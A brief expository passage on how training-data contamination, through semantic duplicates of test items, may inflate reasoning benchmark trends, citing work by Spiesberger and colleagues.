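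Contamination can also distort the trend in benchmark scores. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that part of the improvement on reasoning benchmarks comes from a growing number of semantic duplicates, as training sets have become thousands of times larger since 2020. If so, anyone who extrapolates the trend is partly assuming that future training data will keep covering more of the test.
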